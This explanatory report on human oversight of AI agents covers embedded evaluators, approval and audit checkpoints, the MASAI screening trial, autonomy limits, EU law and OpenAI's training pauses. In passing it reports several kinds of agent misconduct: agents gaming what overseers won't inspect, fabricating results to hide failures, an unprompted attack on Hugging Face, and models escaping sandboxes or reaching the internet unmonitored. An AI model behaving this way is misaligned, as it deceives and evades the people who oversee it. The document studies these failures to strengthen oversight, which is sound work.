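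Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October is closer to the pledge. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees have desks there and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to a few categories such as customer data, legal advice and model design. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can remove passages in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. According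 to *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models.

Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't remove its examiners, while Anthropic's commitment is voluntary.

In a separate project, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared internal data and let METR interview its researchers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the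 details would have helped others to speed up too. Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, so the question of who checks the monitors now applies to METR, although readers at least know how much is missing.

METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

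OpenAI announced its programme a month after Anthropic's, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has four assessors:

- Apollo Research: *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months on whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.
- Transluce: *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, which makes it a check on the checkers.
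- METR: it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed.
- Goodfire: it will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics say this gives assessors far less access than employees have. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the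 relationships.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Apollo's account of the terms on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. thezvi also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

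ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's hope that the access will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", which planted cases can't reveal. A narrow scope agreed in advance makes this less likely, because an assessor who may examine only one training run won't find a failure that occurs elsewhere. METR and OpenAI have also discussed a broader test of OpenAI's monitors, but they had not agreed on its scope when OpenAI announced the programme in November.

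## At which points should people be brought in, and what must they be told?

An engineer has to choose every hour which of her agents' actions to look at. Foster describes a trade-off between interrupting her, which uses up her attention and delays the work, and leaving her out, which risks an error that nobody can reverse. Each checkpoint therefore needs a trigger, the event that brings her in. It also needs a rule for what the agent does if she doesn't reply, because she may be asleep or busy with another agent's request.

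### Approval before irreversible actions

The simplest trigger for human review is an action that nobody can undo, such as paying an invoice, emailing a customer or deleting a table that has no backup. A program recognises the action from a list, holds it and sends the engineer a request for approval. If she refuses, the agent looks for another way to do the task.

If the fleet works ten hours a day, its 10,000 daily actions average 1,000 an hour, or 20 per agent. Suppose the engineer needs three minutes to judge each irreversible action.

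| Share of actions that are irreversible | Requests per hour | Minutes of judging per hour | Reviewers fully occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 30 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 50 | 150 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 300 | 5 |

At 1%, the requests take up half of one engineer's time. At 5%, she could clear only 20 of the 50 requests that arrive each hour, and after ten hours 300 would be waiting. To keep up, she would have to spend no more than 72 seconds on each request, or 36 seconds at 10%, which would hardly leave time to find out what depends on a table.

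Requests also bunch together. If they arrive at random times and each takes a reviewer exactly three minutes, an agent waits an average of 1.5 minutes for her attention when requests fill half of her time, and 13.5 minutes when they fill 90% of it. Reviewers therefore need some spare time. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance. If requests exceed it, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

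The company can also make fewer actions irreversible by keeping backups and delaying outgoing messages. Cutting the irreversible share from 5% to 1% saves the work of two full-time reviewers.

Approval can stop a single destructive command if the engineer recognises it, but the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of the destructive commands planted there. Harm can also build up through reversible steps that never trigger an approval request. Anyone can change the refund rule back, for example, so nobody is asked to approve the change, but customers keep receiving too little until somebody notices.

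When nobody answers, the action stays on hold. This is safe for a deletion, but an agent that has moved half of a database to a new server may leave both halves unusable if it stops there, so it has to request approval before the move begins. Approvals can also become outdated. If an engineer approves a deletion at nine o'clock and the agent carries it out at five, another program may have started using the table in between. Reid and colleagues want the system to check an agent's authority again at the moment the agent acts, especially after delays, retries and handovers between agents.

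### Approval of a plan

The engineer can also come in before the agent does anything and read one plan instead of 40 commands. Asked to tidy the database, the agent might propose to list the tables that nobody has read for a year, archive them and then delete the originals.

Reviewing an agent's plan before it acts is a good way to catch a misunderstanding. The user who told an agent to "clean up old branches" would probably have objected to a plan that mentioned the shared server. But an engineer could approve a plan to "delete unused tables" without realizing that the agent is wrong about which tables are unused.

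The agent may also depart from the plan, because it keeps revising its approach as it works. An approved plan is therefore only a forecast, though Mitchell and colleagues note that developers tend to rely on it. A company can make the plan more binding by having a program compare each action with it and send a new approval request when the agent goes outside it. Reid and colleagues describe a stricter version, meant to prevent data leaks, in which one agent writes a script and a separate program runs it while blocking data from going to unauthorised destinations. The engineer can then approve exactly what will run, but she has to read code to do so.

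Reviewing plans takes less time than reviewing individual actions, but the time still adds up. If each of the 50 agents starts two tasks a day and a plan takes five minutes to read, the engineer needs more than eight hours a day to read them all. She might ask for plans only when a task touches live systems.

Waiting for the engineer's approval does the least harm at this point, because the agent hasn't changed anything yet. It can take on another task or go on reading files until she replies. If the company let plans go ahead after an hour without a reply, they would go ahead unreviewed whenever she was away.

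### Escalation on risk or uncertainty

With escalation, an agent or an automated monitor estimates how risky each action is and passes the worst cases to a person. In principle, it should ask whenever the harm that the person is likely to prevent outweighs the cost of asking:

*p* × *L* × (1 − *m*) > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *L* is the loss if it is, *m* is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer misses, and *c* is the cost of her time and the delay. Suppose a deletion has a 1% chance of destroying data worth $20,000, the reviewer misses 30% of bad deletions, and each question costs $5. Asking her prevents an expected loss of $140, far more than the $5 it costs. If the chance were one in 100,000, asking would prevent an expected loss of only 14 cents and would not be worth the $5.

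Escalation can catch failures that no list of irreversible actions includes, such as an unusually large refund or a message to an unfamiliar address. Its weak point is *p*, which a machine has to estimate. An agent that classes the billing table as obsolete will put the risk near zero and won't escalate. Reid and colleagues note that language models often misstate their confidence, so an agent's reported confidence is a poor trigger by itself. Facts from outside the agent are a better trigger. If the database's log shows that a program read the table four minutes ago, a simple rule can hold the deletion, regardless of the agent's risk estimate.

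Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent could learn what an overseer is unlikely to inspect and confine its problematic behaviour to that. This would defeat any trigger for human review that the agent can predict.

An unanswered escalation is more worrying than other unanswered requests because something has already suggested trouble. The agent should not go ahead, and the request should pass to a second person after a few minutes. Auto mode is cautious and ends the session if an agent has been blocked repeatedly and nobody is there to ask. Ending the session could be harmful while an agent is defending against an attack, so a company that uses agents for such work needs someone on duty at all times.

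### Random audits

An agent can't predict a random audit. A program picks actions by chance, after they have happened, and the engineer examines them in the raw record. If a share *p* of all actions are failures, the chance that *n* random checks find none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So if *n* random checks turn up no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean result would occur less than one time in 20.

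| Random checks without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

A 1% sample of the fleet's work is 100 actions a day. If 20 of the day's 10,000 actions were harmful, the engineer would find none in her sample on about 82% of days. Finding none would still be compatible with as many as 300 harmful actions that day. The formula also assumes that she recognises every harmful action she looks at. If she misses 30% of them, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.3/*n*.

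Audits are much better at finding repeated errors than one-off disasters. A 1% sample has a 1% chance of including one particular action, such as the deletion of the billing table. But if the wrong refund rule affects 300 refunds, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The engineer then has to notice that the amount is wrong, which is easier in an audit because she has time to look up what the customer was owed.

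She could also sample whole transcripts instead of scattered actions. If she reads one of the day's 50 transcripts, she has a 2% chance of picking the one with the deletion, which also shows the earlier step where the agent decided that the table was unused. But she sees less variety, since all 200 actions come from the same agent.

Work continues even if nobody does the audit, so a busy company can easily let it lapse. If the engineer does the audit but skips the long, confusing cases, her sample is no longer random and the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply.

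People outside the company can trigger a review too. Langer and colleagues include a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, who points out that monitoring may cover every output or selected samples, and may also start when an affected person asks for it. Customers may well complain about a refund that is too small, but probably won't report one that is too large.

### Review at fixed stages

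In the last design, work stops at points people chose beforehand, such as before a change joins the main version of the software, before it reaches customers, and after a trial on 1% of them. The engineer reviews a finished piece of work at each point. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of batch review because related actions are easier to judge together. For example, she might see that one agent removed a check on refunds while another raised the maximum refund, though each change looked harmless alone.

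Grouping changes into batches reduces the number of decisions more than the amount of reading. Reviewing 500 changes a day would still take 125 hours if they arrived in five releases. The engineer could approve all five in a day, but she wouldn't have time to read them. Stage reviews also come too late to prevent anything an agent does to a live system between stages.

If nobody does the review, the unfinished work can wait in a separate copy of the software, where it can't hurt customers. But other agents may build on it in the meantime, making it harder to reject each day. A limit on unreviewed work addresses this by stopping the agents when too much is waiting.

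Since each trigger misses things that others catch, a company will probably want several. If 1% of actions are irreversible, the engineer might spend five hours a day on approvals, two on a stage review and one on 20 random checks. After 20 working days she would have made 400 checks, and if all were clean, she could estimate that the failure rate is below about 0.75%. This schedule fills an eight-hour day with no slack, and the fleet runs for ten hours, so the company would need a second person.

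### A machine that directs radiologists

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. A very large Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), tested whether AI could decide which images need the second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial worked.

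Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. It did so after staff had taken the images. Neither the women nor those staff knew which group each woman was in, but the radiologists did. In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

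For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. The software hid these marks at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their reading. They could see the risk score from the start. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to make them quicker to suspect cancer in the high-risk group and less likely to raise false alarms in the rest. The experiments on rare targets showed that knowing how common targets are shifts people's criterion for reporting one, and the trial was designed to use this effect.

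*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reported that the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening. If it did the same in MASAI, screening found cancer in about one in 13 of the 3,800 examinations with two readers, compared with about one in 1,100 of the others.

The results for detection and workload come from Hernström and colleagues. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds data on cancers found after a clear screening, either before the next round or within two years.

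| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Later cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The evidence on later cancers is weaker. Their rate was 12% lower, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did, but it didn't show a decrease.

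Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer cancers diagnosed in the two years after screening. Many of the extra cancers would therefore not have surfaced in that time. Most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and finding them early may help those women. But screening can also find cancers that would never have caused trouble, and two years is too short to tell how many of the extra cancers were harmless.

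The radiologists relied on their own judgement surprisingly often. Their instructions were to call back women with scores in the highest range unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 39% of these women. The software also failed on 342 examinations, which then went to two readers as before.

MASAI tested the whole arrangement at once, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from directing attention and how much from the marks on the images. Its triage rule would also have assigned only one reader to the 55% of later cancers that had scored below 10 in the study of software versions. A second reader would not have caught all of those. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier images of 119 such cancers and found visible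 signs in only 31%.

### Why agents are harder to supervise than mammograms

In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every woman's images, and the AI determined only whether a second would read them too. An engineer who reviews 1% of her fleet's actions leaves the other 99% without any human review. The trial offers little support for leaving actions unreviewed, which is the step that matters most to her.

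People who read mammograms also answer the same question each time, using evidence in the image, but an agent can fail in ways that nobody has listed and that its commands don't reveal. An agent may also finish a deletion in a second, whereas a mammogram doesn't change while it waits to be read.

The Swedish researchers could count the cancers they missed because a cancer registry recorded what happened to the women afterwards. Few companies have a similar record of wrong refunds. When the AI failed, the hospitals relied on radiologists who already knew how to do the whole job without it. A company whose monitor fails can't have people read 1,000 actions an hour instead, so it has to pause the agents.

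Even within medicine, the result may not apply everywhere. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

### What a request should contain

The engineer depends on what the request tells her, and a bare "Allow this command?" tells her very little. This is what she might see before an agent deletes the billing table:

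| Item | What the request says | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Delete the billing table on the live server, 40,000 rows | The exact command waiting to run |
| Authority | The engineer asked the agent to "tidy the database" and did not mention deletion | The original instruction |
| Reversibility | Last backup at 02:00; restoring it takes 40 minutes and loses today's entries | The backup system |
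| Evidence | Three programs use the table; one read it four minutes ago | A search of the code and the database's log |
| Raw record | Links to the relevant lines of the transcript and the log | The logging system |

With this information, the engineer can refuse in seconds. Three minutes per request is realistic only if programs gather such facts beforehand, because she might need half an hour to find them herself. The request should also include its expiry time and what the agent will do if she doesn't reply.

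Agents that give each other work can get around limits on their permissions. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to delete tables might ask a second agent, which is, to do it. The second agent may treat the message as a legitimate order, a failure that security engineers call the "confused deputy". Reid and colleagues argue that a request from another agent should never count as proof of permission. The engineer should be able to see who started the chain of requests and what that person asked for. Foster adds that an agent passing on part of a task should pass on only part of its permissions, so that a helper asked to list tables can't delete them.

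For longer tasks, Foster wants the overseer to see the agent's goals, current state, recent actions and upcoming decisions. Reid and colleagues suggest testing such reports by giving reviewers a completed task and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have stepped in. If reviewers can't do this afterwards, with time to spare, they could hardly have understood the work while it was happening.

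### When the agent writes the summary

None of the items in the table came from the agent's own account. Suppose the engineer had received this instead: "Found one obsolete table. Removing it will simplify the database, and all tests pass." The agent may believe every word. But the tests pass because none of them covers billing, and the agent has stated as fact that the table is obsolete, which is the judgement she is supposed to check. The number of rows is missing because the agent saw no reason to mention it.

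An agent's account of its work can also be false. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that could not finish a task hid the failure, for example by making up a file or substituting another source for one they couldn't reach. Agents may also misreport what a tool returned. A reader can't spot this from the text, since a made-up result can look exactly like a real one.

Mitchell and colleagues propose checking summaries against the raw logs. A program can do this for anything it can count. If the summary mentions three changed files and the log shows five, the program should alert the engineer to the other two. No program can check a word like "obsolete" by counting, so the request should put the facts behind the word next to it. The link to the raw record is useful even if the engineer rarely opens it, because she can do so when something seems odd, and an auditor can use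 it later.

More explanation doesn't always help. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust and that people seldom engage with every detail. The engineer may be persuaded to delete a table just because the justification is two pages long.

### Keeping reviewers alert

Even a well-designed request needs somebody to read it. Researchers have tested some of the measures that might help much more thoroughly than others.

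Planting failures has the best evidence, though that evidence comes from other kinds of work. Students found more rare targets when Becker and colleagues added extra ones, and Anthropic used planted commands to measure what its testers missed. We don't yet know whether planting keeps an engineer alert through months of supervising agents. Measuring her miss rate this way is also slow. If the company plants one bad request a day and she catches 16 of 20 in a month, her true miss rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. That is enough to identify someone who has stopped reading, but not to rank two colleagues. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed plant to trigger a break or retraining. Reid and colleagues also suggest having people judge past cases with plenty of time, then comparing the results with what reviewers catch at their normal workload, to show how much they miss because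 of that workload.

The engineer would see the command and the database's log and record her decision before reading the agent's reasons and the monitor's verdict. This order is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one hears. If she then changed her mind, the record would show what changed it.

In some breast screening studies, radiologists have judged mammograms before seeing some or all of the AI's output. MASAI showed them the AI's score from the start but hid its marks at first. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and women with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading did better than conventional reading. But ScreenTrustCAD added a third opinion to the usual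 two, and MASAI changed several things at once, so neither study isolates the effect of judging first.

Rotation is sensible given the decline in attention that Mackworth measured. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shared shifts, and moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same work, but these are still proposals for agents, not findings. Radiologists in the MASAI trial happened to do something like the last of these, because they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images they would read. All of them therefore kept practising without AI, so the trial doesn't show how they would have done after two years of reading only with it. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest reserving some decisions for people to make unaided, so that they keep the skill to judge the rest.

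Deliberate friction makes approval harder. The engineer might have to choose between two alternatives instead of clicking "yes", or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Simple delays look unpromising, since making people wait before answering did not help them find rare targets in laboratory experiments. Questions that force people to think may work better. But if each answer takes 30 seconds, 100 requests a day would take the engineer another 50 minutes, so she would want such questions only for the few requests with the most at stake. Mitchell and colleagues mention early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. A company that sells agents therefore has a commercial reason to leave the friction out, and its customers may have to ask for it.

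## Should systems be kept to a scale that people can oversee?

Checkpoints and audits spread an engineer's attention over more actions than she can review. A company could instead limit the system to what she can review. At ten seconds per action, she can read about 2,900 actions in an eight-hour day, which is the output of 14 agents. If she needs a minute per action, she can oversee two agents.

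Hardly anyone defends a limit that strict. Most people who want limits would restrict what agents may do by themselves, or slow the development of more capable ones.

### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much the AI model controls. At the lowest level, a program only prints what the model writes. At the second level, the model picks between prepared paths. At the third, it chooses how to use a tool, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it.

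They mainly argue that the more control people give up, the greater the risks to people. A model that gets a fact wrong may choose the wrong tool at one level and set off a chain of errors at the next. An agent free to write and run any code might override human control, which could lead to the worst harms. They therefore prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on a survey of research and product descriptions, and they don't measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. They accept that some benefits also grow with autonomy, such as how much an agent can help. They make a good case that risk rises with autonomy, but they don't show that it outweighs the benefits at any particular level.

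They also leave unclear which agents they would rule out. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". The engineer's 50 agents write and run code, which puts them at the top of the scale, but only within permissions that the company set. An objection to every agent that runs its own code would cover most coding agents in use today, while an objection only to agents without constraints would allow an agent whose permissions let it delete the billing table.

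### Four kinds of limit

A company can limit its agents' autonomy, speed, number or field of use, and each limit leaves different failures possible.

| Limit | Example | A failure that could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Agents may propose changes to live systems but not make them | The engineer approves a harmful proposal |
| Speed | Each agent may take 56 actions a day instead of 200 | One of the 56 deletes the billing table |
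| Number | The company runs 14 agents instead of 50 | One of the 14 deletes the billing table |
| Field of use | No agent may work on billing | An agent deletes customers' addresses |

Fifty slow agents and 14 fast ones both produce 2,800 actions a day, so the engineer has the same amount to read. The slow agents give her more time to react between steps, but she has to keep track of 50 tasks instead of 14. Limiting the agents' speed or number doesn't help much against a single disastrous command.

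Restricting where an agent is used can limit the damage it does when its judgement is poor. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes experiments in which Claude ran small office shops. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A newspaper can tolerate such failures in an office shop, but a hospital can't risk similar ones when ordering medicine.

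### Slowing the frontier

The four limits apply to agents that already exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants AI companies to increase the capabilities of new models more slowly. He runs Anthropic, so he is proposing a limit on his own business, although it would cost Anthropic less if it also applied to competitors.

Two things convinced Amodei. One is that AI now does much of the work of building the next AI. He thinks this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results if nobody restrains it. The other is a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over computers across the internet, though he gives no calculation for that forecast.

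He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can study how to prevent this behaviour. He believes spending an extra year or two on making models safer could greatly reduce the risk. Under pacing as he describes it, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and embedded evaluators would confirm that it was. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and their governments to seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

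Slower development could give people time to improve their monitors before the gap between overseer and system, which Engels and colleagues studied, widens further.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes a legal speed limit. According to the details quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), for perhaps 60 to 90 days a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. This would let people check AI one generation at a time, testing the new model before it helped build its successor.

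Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that keeping to it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60-to-90-day version would delay it by about two months. Both figures are the middle values of wide ranges from his model.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer of 14 days absurdly small. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible choice is to stop. If self-improving AI goes through six more generations, as he assumes for the sake of argument, six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The longer total is close to what Amodei hopes for, but Lifland's estimates suggest the real delay would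 be much shorter, presumably because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

### What European law demands

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

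- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

The list covers all four steps of oversight. Its mention of a safe state matters because an agent halfway through moving a database can't simply freeze. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

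Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses automation bias by requiring that overseers be helped to stay aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, since wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. The article doesn't set a maximum miss rate or require anyone to test overseers by planting errors and counting how many they find.

One part of the article does make the use of a system's output depend on how many people are available to check it. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for the police and border authorities. If each of the two checks takes three minutes, 1,000 matches require 100 hours of work. An organisation that can't supply those hours has to act on fewer matches.

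These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, they will not apply to many agents. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Article 14 would probably not apply to the engineer's fleet if it only maintained software, but it would apply to agents that screened job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to agents, because companies build agents to work largely without people. The Act assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, but an agent can take on new tasks and tools every day.

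### Proof before use

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made entirely by a machine, some require that officials be free to overrule the machine, and others require officials' involvement to be "meaningful".

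Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect of them. More seriously, he argues that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and the official can then take the blame for the algorithm's errors.

A promise of human discretion can help a disputed system win approval, as it did in a Wisconsin case. Eric Loomis objected that a judge had considered a score from a secret commercial formula that estimated his risk of reoffending. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court ruled that courts could keep using such scores if they came with written warnings about their limits and did not determine the sentence. The judge's discretion is a safeguard only if the judge can tell when a score is wrong.

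Green wants institutions to carry the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

If the engineer's employer followed the same rule, it would plant harmful commands in a trial before giving her 50 agents. If she caught 90% of them with ten agents and 40% with 50, the company would have a reason to stop at ten. It would also have to decide beforehand what miss rate it could accept, which Article 14 doesn't require.

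Under Green's rule, an agency that waits for good evidence before using a system continues with its present methods, which may be worse. But the rule at least lets the company learn that the oversight doesn't work before anyone depends on it.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

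One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the control room's designers had given them misleading information.

An operator can also be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the person supervising it was looking at her phone. US safety investigators blamed her inattention, but also faulted Uber for not addressing the complacency that comes with watching automation. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

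The engineer with 50 agents has less control than the person in that car, who had only one machine to watch. If she approves 100 actions a day and audits another 20, she sees 1.2% of the 10,000 actions she is responsible for. If an agent deletes the billing table, the company's records will show her as its supervisor. The manager who gave her 50 agents may have had more influence on the outcome, because that decision determined how much she could check.

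Courts don't have to accept such an arrangement. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) mention a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument. They also report that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. Such cases direct liability towards the company but don't prevent it from disciplining the engineer.

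### Legal limits inside the agent's operation

Blycha and colleagues want to build legal limits into the way agents run. Under their proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a company would register each agent to an identified legal person, such as the company itself. Each agent would carry digital legal terms, and software would check its actions against them as it worked. The check could also account for the laws in force at that moment. An authorized party could revoke the agent's authority.

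Suppose tax law requires the company to keep its billing records for seven years. An agent that tried to delete them would fail the check before the command ran, even if the engineer was asleep. The register would also show who was legally responsible for the agent, which could otherwise be hard to determine if the agent belonged to another company.

Much depends on how precisely people write the terms. A program can easily enforce "pay no more than $500", but "treat customers fairly" requires interpretation. If an AI model does the interpreting, the company has added another monitor that can miss things. Registration also doesn't restrain unregistered agents unless other companies refuse to deal with them. And if the engineer were registered instead of the company, she could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she had little control over.

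Blycha and colleagues acknowledge several of these gaps, listing participants outside the framework as a limitation and a formal specification, a threat model and empirical validation as open questions. There is therefore no evidence yet that the limits the architecture proposes would work.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026, OpenAI showed that an AI company can stop some of its most important work. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused training aimed at upcoming products for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

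In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors.

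The pause also led to a longer-lasting limit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training. But outsiders could not confirm all the repairs. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

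Together, the two-week and 11-day pauses lasted less than a month, while Amodei wants an extra year or two. OpenAI chose when to stop, what to fix and when to start again. Both pauses followed incidents, so they don't show that a company would stop before anything went wrong.

Anthropic provides some evidence that a company might slow down voluntarily. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, without an incident to prompt it. Amodei said the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Other research continued, so Lifland estimates from his model that the postponement delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this slightly understates the effect.

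### What limits cost

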